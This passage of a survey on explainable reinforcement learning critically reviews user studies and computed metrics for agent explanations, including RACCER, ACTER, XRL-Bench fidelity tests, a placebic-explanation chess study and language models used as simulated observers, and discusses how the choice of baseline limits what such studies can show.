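A small change to a screen may produce a situation the agent would never reach. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the agent would choose the desired action. It favors sequences that are short, that the agent is likely to follow, and that still lead to the desired action when chance events intervene. It weights these three criteria equally and discards any state in which the agent would not choose the desired action.

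The delivery robot would never reach the counterfactual state with 5 units at the depot, because it would not drive back there after charging. If the question is when the robot would head for the goal, RACCER would be more likely to show the robot two steps later, at the charger with a full battery. This explains when the robot will head for the goal rather than what would have to be different now for it to do so.

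Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in a five-by-five grid, where an agent has to shoot a dragon and can chop down trees and walls that block its shot. They recruited 153 people and analysed data from 58 in the GANterfactual-RL group and 63 in the RACCER group. For each of two agents, participants studied ten situations with counterfactual states, then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without counterfactual states.

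| Measure | RACCER | GANterfactual-RL | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions predicted correctly | 76.19% | 70.94% | 0.0185 |
| Right agent chosen for a given aim | 53.17% | 58.62% | 0.6509 |

The gain in prediction is about one more correct answer in 20. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either method helped, or whether the weaker one did harm. In separate tests on the same grid, GANterfactual-RL's states led to the stated action only 58% of the time, while RACCER's always did. Some participants in the baseline group may therefore have learned false rules. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that GANterfactual-RL did poorly on such measures because its design suits images rather than small grids.

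The RACCER group rated its explanations as significantly more useful (p = 0.0057), complete (p = 0.0095) and detailed (p = 0.0190). Only the difference in usefulness would remain significant after correcting for the seven ratings compared. The groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy, reliable or actionable they found the explanations.

### Which action caused the crash?

RACCER looks ahead from the current state, while *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) explains a failure by looking back at the actions before it. In the paper's example, a car hits another vehicle. A counterfactual state might show that the car would have been safe in the left lane, but this is little use if another car was blocking that lane. ACTER instead searches for a counterfactual sequence, a changed version of the last few actions that would have avoided the crash.

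In the highway task, the search covers the last five actions. It replays the traffic exactly as it was and keeps only action sequences that avoid the crash. Of these, it favours those that change few actions, change them only slightly, change recent ones, and would also avoid the crash if other drivers behaved differently. These aims can conflict, so the method returns several options, such as slowing down or changing lanes.

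The user study had an unusually well-matched baseline. Both groups saw which earlier action could be changed to prevent the crash, but only the ACTER group saw what the car should have done instead. The 60 participants studied ten crashes with explanations, then had to identify the action to change in nine new crashes without explanations and say how to prevent each crash.

| Task | With the alternative action | Without it |
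|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

With 30 people per group, these percentages correspond to 115 versus 114 correct answers in the first task and 46 versus 50 in the second. If we treat all answers as independent, rough 95% intervals exclude an advantage of more than about 9 percentage points for identifying the action and 5 for correcting the failure. The true intervals are probably wider because each person gave nine answers. A large benefit still looks unlikely for this task and these non-expert participants.

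The ACTER group nevertheless felt more confident that it understood the agent (p = 0.0342) and rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. The tests were one-sided, and none of these results would remain significant after correction for all eight ratings. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that counterfactuals may give people false confidence. They also suggest that chains of events are harder to learn from than single states.

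*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) found a related preference in a 17-person study of explanations in rule-based smart environments. Participants preferred counterfactual explanations when they wanted to solve a problem, and causal ones for their simpler language and when time was short. ACTER's results are a reason not to treat such preferences as evidence that the preferred explanations will help people solve more problems.

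Both ACTER groups were also much better at finding the faulty action than at correcting it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) measures whether models can diagnose failed runs by other language-model agents, which do jobs such as refunding customers or editing code. It similarly examines whether a model that can explain a failure afterwards could also have prevented it. To judge a diagnosis, a program restores the situation before the faulty step, corrects the step and lets the agent continue. The diagnosis is right if the agent then succeeds.

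### When something in the surroundings has changed

An agent can also fail because its surroundings differ from what it learned to expect. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, generate a picture of the situation in which the agent would have acted as the user wanted. The agent already has a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The researchers train a reverse model to predict the previous state from the next state and the action that led to it. When a user names the action the agent should have taken, the world model predicts its result, and the reverse model then predicts the state that should have come before.

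In one experiment, an agent tried to make coffee from a fictional recipe after researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. All 70 participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected. Participants had to choose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The group with the extra pictures identified the causes significantly better, and also reported higher satisfaction and trust and a lower mental load.

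This success is compatible with ACTER's null result. The agent was deliberately overfitted to one fixed kitchen, so a picture of what it expected closely resembled the kitchen before the change. Participants could find the missing object by comparing that picture with the changed kitchen. Participants in the ACTER study had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, with no explanation in front of them. A photograph of the original kitchen would have been a good baseline for the coffee experiment, because it would have shown whether people needed the agent's expectations at all.

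### Has an update made the agent better?

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested how people judge a changed policy. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava in a grid, then corrected its mistakes. From a set of ready-made policies, the system offered the one that best matched these corrections as an update. Each participant went through this process five times. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

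Of the 280 people analysed, 69 were in a control group that received each update automatically. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose one. Both policies played on the board the person had given feedback on, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The last format, which Solomon and colleagues call "salient contrast", is a contrastive explanation of a whole policy, with the old policy as the foil.

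People who saw the salient contrast were best at choosing the policy that did better on average across 18 boards. Their advantage was largest for harmful updates, where they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board as before (p = 0.0002). For helpful updates, the result was reversed on the feedback board itself, with 89.8% correct after a demonstration on that board and 77.7% after a salient contrast.

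The comparison with the control group is less meaningful, because that group made no choices. Its share of "correct" choices only reflects how often updates happened to help. The tests also seem to have treated every choice as a separate data point, since the reported statistics are too large for one score per person. This probably makes the p-values too small, although a gap of 30 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

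A more practical difficulty is that the system needed the true reward to find the most revealing board, and with that information it could simply report which policy scores higher. Real users' preferences are only partly known, so the system would have to look for boards where the two policies behave differently and let users judge which behaviour they prefer. Solomon and colleagues did not test that version.

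Participants were about equally satisfied with all three demonstrations. They thought the same-board demonstration was best at showing how their feedback had changed the agent, even though it was much worse at exposing harmful updates.

### How far action prediction carries over

A single action can reveal little about an agent's goal. In the Ms. Pacman study, participants who read a sentence stating the agent's next action identified its goal only 29% of the time. At nine of the 20 screens, agents with different goals chose the same action.

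The RACCER study suggests that being able to predict an agent's actions in many situations may not be enough to identify its goals. Its two groups of participants predicted 71–76% of actions correctly, but neither did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing when asked which agent would keep costs low and which would finish quickly. The agents differed most clearly at walls, which one went around and the other chopped down, and people could predict most of an agent's moves without noticing this difference. The study measured both abilities in the same people but reported only group averages, so it is unknown whether the better predictors were also better at choosing an agent.

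Action prediction is therefore a poor substitute for testing directly whether people can identify goals or faults, and the best format depends on the question. For goals, the best evidence favours footage of the agent's behaviour and direct statements of its reward. Counterfactual states helped people work out which objects mattered to an agent, and pictures of the expected situation helped them find what had changed in its environment. People judged an update best when they saw both policies in a situation where the difference mattered. No format has yet been shown to help non-experts correct an agent's faulty action, and ACTER, the method designed for this, did no better than pointing to the action.

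## Comparisons computed without human participants

Observers rarely know why an agent acted, so they can't easily tell a true explanation from a plausible one. A program often can, by changing the agent's input and running the agent again. It can also score thousands of explanations for less than the cost of a hundred-person study. It is harder to compute whether an explanation helps anyone, and the few studies that compared computed scores with human results found only partial agreement.

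### Is the explanation true of the agent?

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation is true of the agent it describes. If an explanation ranks features by importance, a program can alter the top-ranked ones and check whether the agent's choice changes. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, do this in two ways. The first sets features to zero and records how often the agent still picks the same action. The second adds a little random noise to some features and measures the average change in the agent's output f:

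gap = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here x is the real state and x′ is the altered one. If the ranking is right, altering important features should make a big difference, and altering unimportant features should make little difference.

The benchmark covers six games, including an online basketball game with 520 numbers per state, and seven ways of weighting features. These are the results for the pole-balancing task CartPole:

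| Method | Same action, important features zeroed (lower is better) | Same action, unimportant features zeroed (higher is better) | Gap, noise in important features (higher is better) | Gap, noise in unimportant features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
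| DeepSHAP | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Puri and colleagues' method | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| TabularLIME | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced together with the benchmark, had the best zeroing scores here and in seven of the eight such comparisons across the four games with numerical states. But in the noise test, its ranking of CartPole's features appears reversed, since adding noise to the "unimportant" features changed the output more than adding noise to the "important" ones. Both tests are supposed to measure fidelity. One possible reason for the conflict is that TabularSHAP explains a set of decision trees trained to copy the agent's actions, and these trees may respond to small changes differently from the agent.

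Zero is also an odd replacement value. In CartPole, it means a centred cart or an upright pole, which are ordinary values. For the delivery robot, it would mean an empty battery, and a policy that goes to the charger at 3 units would probably still go there at 0. The test would then count the battery as unimportant, although raising it to 5 changes the route.

Chess players did much better with Puri and colleagues' saliency maps than with Greydanus and colleagues'. In the benchmark, however, the two methods have similar fidelity scores in CartPole and nearly identical ones in Lunar Lander. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but nobody could have predicted the chess result from the fidelity scores.

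These tests don't work for explanations that don't rank features. For example, "On the direct route, the robot would have stopped two steps short of the goal" has no weights to test. A program can check this claim by simulating the direct route, just as it can check a counterfactual state by running the agent in that state. Researchers score causal graphs on the accuracy of their predictions, as they did for action influence models and CausalXRL, but this accuracy can't be compared directly with a zeroing score. Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing different types of explanation in user studies with objective measures of success instead.

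Fidelity scores are still worth computing before a user study. In *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rosenfeld (2021) argues that if an explanation follows a different logic from the agent's, users' satisfaction with it proves little, because the study may only have confirmed what its designers hoped to find.

### Stability and size

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the state changes slightly. XRL-Bench divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the state and takes the largest result among nearby states. Suppose the delivery robot's battery rises 25%, from 4 to 5 units, and the battery's weight in the explanation falls 50%, from 0.8 to 0.4. The ratio is 2, and lower is better. In CartPole, Integrated Gradients scored 13.7, while the method from Greydanus and colleagues scored 54.7.

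This measure has a loophole, since a method that gave the same weights in every state would get a perfect 0. It may also penalize a correct explanation for changing at 5 units, where the robot does change its route.

Shorter explanations should be easier to follow, so Rosenfeld proposes a penalty for length:

penalty = λ × (number of rules − c)

With a penalty of λ = 0.005 per rule and c = 1 rule exempt, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02 from its performance score. Rosenfeld proposes the same penalty for the number of input features. He claims that such metrics can't suffer from confirmation bias, but someone must still choose λ and c, and a high λ will favour whichever method produces the shortest explanations.

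In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to measure how easily a person could work through a whole policy. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks and rewrote them as plain Python programs without loops or hidden operations. They measured each program's size in bytes and the time it took to choose an action. These two measures can differ a lot because a program may use only a small part of its code for each action. For example, a balanced decision tree with 128 end points contains 127 questions, but each decision uses only seven.

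Trees ranked as easier to follow than neural networks when measured by running time, but when size was the measure, a neural network could outperform a tree with a similar number of parameters. A small neural network gave the best balance of simplicity and reward in Lunar Lander and a tree did in Pong, so no type of policy was best in every task.

Kohler and colleagues say that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier published user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations. They did not show their own policies to anyone. Measurements made on a processor can mislead, because a processor multiplies by 22.592 almost as easily as it compares two numbers, while most people find the multiplication harder. Size can also mislead. In Narayanan and colleagues' maze, people were slower with a large contrastive tree than with an equally large complete one.

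### Four ways to find a counterfactual state

A common measure for counterfactual states is sparsity, the share of features that differ from the real state. If the delivery robot's state consists of battery, distance and parcel weight, changing only the battery gives a sparsity of 0.33.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compares four counterfactual generators on a simulated bike-sharing system, in which an agent moves bikes among five stations and each state has 38 features. The generators are GANterfactual-RL, adapted to use numbers instead of images, RACCER, and two variants of RACCER. RACCER-Advance uses a faster search through future actions, and RACCER-Rewind changes past actions. All four generators found a counterfactual for 99 of 100 selected states.

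| Generator | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 14–16 hours | Under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

A state counted as plausible if it broke none of three rules, such as that a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity. The RACCER versions were bound to score well on plausibility because they only visit states that the simulator produces. Even the sparsest method changed about 12 of the 38 features, so the observer still has to work out which of those changes mattered. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how useful the explanations are to people.

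Gajcin and Dusparic's experiment with the dragon grid gives some idea of how well such scores predict results with people. RACCER's states produced the stated action more often than GANterfactual-RL's, by 42 percentage points, but people given RACCER's explanations correctly predicted only 5 percentage points more actions.

### A language model in place of the observer

A program can also stand in for the observer. Researchers ask a language model to predict what an agent will do, first without an explanation and then with one:

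gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

Unlike a masking test, a simulated observer can evaluate any explanation that can be put into words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used one to compare feature-based explanations with reasons that the models wrote themselves. The models gave single answers to questions about short passages, not sequences of actions. The observer, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the gain in percentage points for three models.

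| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The feature-based format beat the self-written one for some versions of the two formats but not others. A whole sentence helped far more than a justification, and a single word didn't help at all.

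The reasoning's high score may overstate how well it explains Llama. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models, by 18.2 points on average, so much of the benefit came from help with the passage rather than from information about Llama. An explanation of a game-playing agent could likewise improve predictions of other agents by stating a rule of the game.

Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) checked this kind of test against people, using yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Among 28 people, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The people saw a smaller set of explanations, all from GPT-4, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. The model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time,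 compared with about 50% expected from two unrelated guessers.

Part of the models' gain may come from the scoring method. On one set of questions, the weaker model scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It could apparently decline to guess, so an explanation could raise its score just by making it answer more often. The stronger model gained less because it already predicted well, so the same explanation will score lower as simulated observers improve.

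*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a score for training, rewarding a language model when other models can infer an agent's decision from the explanation it writes. The language model isn't given the decision, so it can't just repeat it. In evaluations by both people and models, on StarCraft battles and exam questions, its explanations led to more accurate predictions than those of rival training methods. The human evaluations matter more here, because a language model trained on other models' inferences can be expected to do well when models evaluate it.

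### Explanations written by language models

AXIS, a method from the lead researcher of CEMA, lets a language model query a driving simulator about what would happen if a vehicle were removed or acted differently. After up to ten rounds, the model writes an explanation. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested AXIS with five language models in ten scenarios. To evaluate the explanations, another language model, Claude 3.5, used each one to pick the car's goal and next action from four options. The table shows the percentage it got right.

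| Writer | Goal, model alone | Goal, with AXIS | Action, model alone | Action, with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59 | 73 | 59 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50 | 73 | 59 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 64 | 27 | 64 |
| o4-mini | 55 | 68 | 59 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 50 | 59 | 50 |

Without any explanation, the judge got 56% of goals and 53% of actions right. Causal information from the simulator therefore seems to help the judge identify goals, but action prediction became worse for three of the five writers. The percentages fit 22 questions, so a rise from 59% to 73% is three more correct answers.

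The judge also rated AXIS explanations as more correct for all five writers, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. But for each question, Gyevnár and colleagues kept the AXIS explanation from the round the judge rated highest for quality and correctness, while the model working alone had no rounds to choose from. Picking the best of several attempts would raise the score even if the simulator added nothing. Gyevnár and colleagues also noticed that the judge gave lower scores to explanations that left out exact times and distances, which people might find superfluous. They plan a study with people.

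*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) did test its explanations with people, who predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Their odds of being right were 4 to 18 times higher with the new method than with the three baselines: a language-model explanation based only on the state, a template, and no explanation. The method's explanations did not differ significantly from those written by human experts, but this doesn't prove that they were as good.

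### When the agent is a language model

Language models now also act as agents that search the web, run code and use other tools over many steps. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared feature weights with diagnoses based on the full record of a run, for agents that handle airline bookings or look things up online. A language model read each record and marked which rules of good behaviour the agent had broken, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. Losing track of the current situation was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The feature weights, computed with SHAP and LIME, could show which kinds of behaviour went with success across many runs, but they couldn't reliably show what went wrong in a particular run. The test suited the diagnoses, because they list the rules the agent broke.

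Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, compared three ways of explaining such runs and had both a person and a model judge the results. Their own method splits the user's request into requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent acts as if a requirement is settled and whether the record contains evidence for that, and a language model then turns this report into a short text. In the second version, a language model fills in the whole report in one go. In the third, it explains the raw record directly. These are the shares of explanations that received a positive rating for overall quality, out of 86 that both judges rated:

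| Explanation based on | Human judge | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Report built step by step | 97% | 91% |
| Report written in one go | 55% | 68% |
| Raw record | 22% | 83% |

The person and the model both ranked the new method first but ordered the other two differently. Of the 18 explanations from raw records that the person rated poorly, the model also rated three poorly. Vineis and colleagues suggest that the person and the model may differ in how they weigh fluency and apparent completeness against evidence. The human ratings seem to come from a single annotator, so another person might have been less strict.

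The model did better when it had the step-by-step report to check against. It flagged 14 of the 16 explanations that the annotator had found unfaithful to the record. The published percentages imply that it also flagged about 20 that the annotator had accepted. Most of these came from the two rival methods, perhaps because the report came from the new method.

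## How baselines are chosen and what each can show

The baseline researchers choose determines what their study can show. Vineis and colleagues' method got high ratings from a human judge, but these would mean little if the judge had rated explanations of the raw record just as highly. A method that does better than no explanation may have done so only by giving people something to read, and one that outperforms a method from 2009 may still be worse than one from 2023.

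### Six kinds of baseline

| Baseline | What a better result can show | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Having the explanation helps | Only a video of the robot turning towards the charger |
| Placebic explanation | The content of the explanation helps | "The robot took this route because it was the best one." |
| Older published method | The new method is better than that one | A sentence naming the feature that Elizalde's rule ranks highest |
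| Variant of the same method | The part that differs helps | The contrastive explanation without its foil |
| Human-written explanation | How near the method comes to what people offer | A warehouse worker's account of the trip |
| Strongest current rival | The method is the best available | Whichever method has done best on the same task |

Some studies compare people's performance with chance rather than with that of a group that gets no explanation. In the StarCraft study, people did better than chance just from watching the game, so beating chance there would not show that an explanation had taught them anything.

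Chance was a reasonable substitute for a group that saw no explanations when measuring accuracy in Ms. Pacman, because the screens that Towers and colleagues used gave no clue to the agent's goal on their own. But chance provides no baseline for confidence. Participants were often overconfident, and without a group that saw no explanations, we can't tell whether the explanations caused this.

Comparing variants of one method is the clearest way to test the effect of a single part. In Gajcin and Dusparic's ACTER study, for example, the explanations differed only in whether they included the alternative action. But both variants in such a comparison may be useless. The ACTER study can't show whether either version helped, because it had no group without explanations.

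### Empty explanations in a chess lesson

People may like an explanation simply because they got one. Researchers can check this by using a placebic explanation as a baseline, which has the form of an explanation but tells the reader nothing new. The psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz wrote about "placebic" information in 1978. In a small 2019 study of a nutrition app, Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations raised perceived trust about as much as real ones.

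In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tried placebic explanations on people practising two chess tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, solved up to ten practice puzzles and then up to five test puzzles. Each puzzle required two correct moves.

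After a wrong move in the practice section, a simulated AI assistant recommended the best one. Nobody got help in the test. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also read a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the assistant always recommended the best move. The third group read what the researchers call an actionable explanation, which gives information people can use again. For the same puzzle, it was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation themselves.

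The score for each puzzle combined the number of moves with the time taken:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

The actionable group's average test score was 0.129, which is what someone who found the two moves in 30 seconds would score. The placebic group's average was 0.102, which is what someone who needed 48 seconds would score.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the practice analysis | 29 | 34 | 39 |
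| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| People in the test analysis | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| People who answered the survey | 29 | 32 | 35 |

In the test, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = 0.024), but its lead over the group with no explanation was only close to significant. During practice, the placebic group did significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.024), but this advantage had disappeared by the test.

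A study that relied on the survey would have missed this difference. Participants rated nine statements about their satisfaction with the practice section, their satisfaction with the assistant, and how well it explained its moves. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three topics (p = 0.504, 0.851 and 0.213). People were about equally satisfied with placebic and actionable explanations, even though only the actionable ones taught them something they could use.

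### How much the chess study can support

Shymanski and colleagues expected both results to favour explanations in general. They claim in their abstract to have shown that most explanations, whatever their quality, make users more satisfied. The data don't support this, because neither group with explanations was significantly more satisfied than the group without, and average satisfaction was slightly lower with explanations.

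The finding that the two groups were "about equally satisfied" is also uncertain, because the researchers did not test for equivalence. With groups of 32 and 35 people, a 95% interval around an observed difference of zero would still extend about half a standard deviation in each direction, so the study could have missed a moderate preference for either kind of explanation.

The performance result has weaknesses too. The score doesn't distinguish skill from haste, because four moves in 15 seconds earn the same 0.129 as two moves in 30. The researchers removed the 44% of test attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, though they removed nearly the same share from each group. The statistical tests also seem to have treated each puzzle attempt as a separate data point, although one person could contribute five, which would make the p-values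 too small.

A placebic explanation may also do harm, which would make the explanation compared with it look better. The actionable group scored 0.027 points higher than the placebic group, but 0.008 of that difference came from the placebic group scoring below the group with no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that placebic explanations gave people confidence without knowledge. A difference of 0.008 is too small to establish that, but it is a reason to also include a group without explanations.

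Shymanski and colleagues list the interface among their study's limits. The rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed participants and cancelled out any gain in satisfaction. The group without explanations had fewer interruptions, so it differed from the other groups in more than the lack of explanations. The survey also did not measure trust or comprehensibility, and no participant saw more than one kind of explanation.

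The task limits what the study can contribute to research on agents. In their plans for future work, Shymanski and colleagues say that their explanations were mainly meant to teach reusable knowledge, and that they intend to study cases in which people work with an agent. A fork is a feature of the position, regardless of who makes the move. Each puzzle had only one right answer, so a participant who found it had also predicted the assistant's choice. A flawed agent would sometimes choose a different move, so an explanation that taught people good chess could make their predictions of its choices worse.

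### A rival that may have worked as a placebo

The StarCraft study may have included an unlabelled placebic baseline. The relevant-variable sentences that Madumal and colleagues adapted from an older method gave observers almost no new information, and people who read them predicted hardly better than people who read nothing. If the sentences were in effect placebic, the causal group's lead over the people who read them shows that the content of the causal explanations helped, but not that causal explanations are better than the older method at its best.

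Khan and colleagues' older method would have been hard to use in full. It calculates the frequencies in its sentences from the task's transition probabilities, but the StarCraft agent had learned by trial and error, without a model of those probabilities. This may be why the baseline kept little more than the older method's wording, although the researchers could have estimated the frequencies by counting events in recorded games.

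The full method also chooses its wording case by case. In Khan and colleagues' implementation, template 1 applies only if the recommended action leads to the situation at least twice as often as any other action, or correspondingly less often if the situation is one to avoid. Template 2 covers smaller margins, and template 3 covers the rest. Khan and colleagues also counted the sentences needed to prove that an action is best. For university course recommendations, one sentence was enough in 134 of 182 situations. For a system that guides people with dementia through washing their hands, all 382 situations needed more than one sentence, and 25 needed six.

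An adaptation that always gives one sentence from one template would therefore not have fully justified any handwashing recommendation. For the delivery robot, it would produce the sentence "going to the charger is likely to increase the battery level", without comparing how long the battery lasts on each route.

### Turning numbers into sentences

Copying a method faithfully can also produce a weak baseline. In one of Khan and colleagues' own explanations, two courses are likely to take the student to "CoursesCompleted = 6, TermNumber = Final about 0.86 times". Since a student reaches the end of the final term only once, this means an 86% chance of completing six courses by then. If researchers keep the original wording, their results depend on participants' patience with it as much as on the method. Rewriting the explanation gives the baseline a better chance of doing well, but the researchers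 are then no longer testing the published version.

In the driving study, every explanation had to follow the word "because". This format suits explanations that cite features of the traffic better than ones that cite likelihoods, as Wang and colleagues' method does. For the delivery robot, such an explanation might be "the robot went to the charger because there was a 90% chance that the charger was free", which oddly presents a background probability as a reason.

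Nashed, Goldman and colleagues had some reason to expect Wang and colleagues' method to do poorly. In their overview of earlier work, they note that people are not good at using the kind of numerical information it provides. Its sentences came last in the ranking, which fits what was already known about people and probabilities. The result gives little evidence of how the causal method would compare with a stronger baseline.

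### Why researchers choose the baselines they do

Convenience probably plays a large part in the choice of baselines. Nashed, Goldman and colleagues say that the older methods, apart from a few more complex ones, need little computation and are easy to implement. Their overview lists seven earlier methods, and they used three in the ranking, one each for state factors, rewards and transitions. For state factors and rewards, they used methods from 2009 although they could have chosen ones from 2018 or 2019. They did not use reward decomposition, the basis of the reward bars that helped people in Septon and colleagues' experiments. They call the three baselines state-of-the-art systems, although the newest was nine years old when the journal version appeared in 2025.

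Some methods are easier to put into words than others. In the driving study, features, rewards and probabilities all fitted into one sentence template, but the study could not have ranked a saliency map or a video with them without turning it into a different kind of explanation. Towers and colleagues instead deliberately mixed video, images and text. They also chose two methods that explain the agent's future and two that explain only its next action. This selection covers more of the field, but the most successful method was also the only one to use video, which may partly explain its success.

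Researchers probably also choose some baselines because the code is available, though they seldom mention this when they justify their choice. Shared materials could make better baselines easier to use. Towers and colleagues released their trained agents and explanation methods, and Gyevnar and colleagues released the human explanations from their driving study as the HEADD dataset. A later study of the same scenarios could use those explanations without collecting new ones.

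### What people know when they write the baseline

Human-written explanations are an imperfect standard because their writers may know more or less than the program. Khan and colleagues showed 37 students three course recommendations with explanations from their method and two with explanations from university advisors. When asked what was most convincing, 57% of the students chose both kinds of explanation together, 32% chose the advisors' alone and 11% chose the program's alone. About two-thirds found the advisors' explanations easier to understand.

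The two kinds of explanation accompanied different recommendations, which may account for part of the difference. Advisors also told the researchers that they consider students' interests and career plans. The program had no information about either, so its poor results may be partly due to missing information rather than to how it explained its recommendations.

The human writers in Gyevnar and colleagues' study knew less, because they had only watched the scenarios and had no access to the car's planner. Their explanations were informed guesses. If a program's explanations are rated as highly as theirs, the program is about as convincing as a sensible bystander, but its explanations may still be wrong about why the car acted as it did.

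### Leaving a rival out

Researchers sometimes have a good reason to exclude a method from a comparison. Gyevnar and Towers point out that some explanations contain the answer to the test question. For example, if people have to say which change to a state would alter the agent's action, a counterfactual state shows them the answer, so a high score for that method would be meaningless.

The objections that Nashed, Goldman and colleagues raise against action influence models are less decisive. They note that the models need a causal graph in advance, discrete actions, and variables at which the causal chains end. None of these requirements would have prevented using the models on the driving task. The car chose from a limited set of manoeuvres, and someone could have drawn a graph leading from lanes and gaps to collisions and travel time. Drawing the graph would have taken work and introduced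 the researchers' own judgement. But without an action influence model, the ranking compares one causal method with three that aren't causal, and can't show whether this causal method is better than another.

Zhang and colleagues left action influence models out of CausalXRL's computational tests because, they argue, the two methods explain different things. Each arrow in an action influence model corresponds to an action. In a strategy game such as MicroRTS, however, an arrow between two unit counts may summarize many simultaneous moves by both players, so it doesn't correspond to any single action.

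This is convincing for MicroRTS, but two of the four test tasks were CartPole and LunarLander, in which one agent takes one action at a time. Madumal and colleagues had already used action influence models to predict actions in both. The test also measured how often each model predicted the agent's action, not how well it explained that action, and the decision trees and linear models used as baselines don't explain strategy through a causal graph. If two methods explain different things, that is a reason not to compare their explanations, but a weak reason not to compare predictions that both can make.

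Published results can't replace a direct comparison. In LunarLander, the best action influence model predicted 72.1% of actions and CausalXRL predicted 88.7%, but the two papers trained their agents separately, and CausalXRL's test excluded moments when its graph had no arrow leading to the action. Decision tree accuracy in LunarLander also differs between papers. The small tree in the distal study by Madumal and colleagues reached 72.8%, while the tree in Zhang and colleagues' test reached 85.1%.

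The closest rival may be a 2023 method by Yu and colleagues, which learns the graph of an action influence model from data and can handle continuous actions. Zhang and colleagues object that the statistical tests it uses to find the graph become very slow as the number of variables grows. But in their own timings, two standard algorithms that use such tests took at most 23.2 seconds per graph, compared with at most 0.5 seconds for CausalXRL. CausalXRL is faster, but 23 seconds per graph would not have prevented a comparison of accuracy.

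### The main human studies by baseline

| Type of baseline | Study | Comparison | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Madumal and colleagues, StarCraft II | Causal chains or nothing | Causal chains help people predict actions |
| No explanation | Anderson and colleagues, tank game | Saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither | The displays improve people's mental models |
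| No explanation | Alabdulkarim and colleagues, Crafter | Described consequences or nothing | The descriptions help people predict actions |
| Chance | Towers and colleagues, Ms. Pacman | Four formats and a 25% guessing rate | A format helps people identify goals |
| Placebic | Shymanski and colleagues, chess | Named tactic or empty sentence | Naming the tactic helps people solve puzzles |
| Published method | Madumal and colleagues, StarCraft II | Causal chains or relevant variables | Causal chains are better than a simplified older method |
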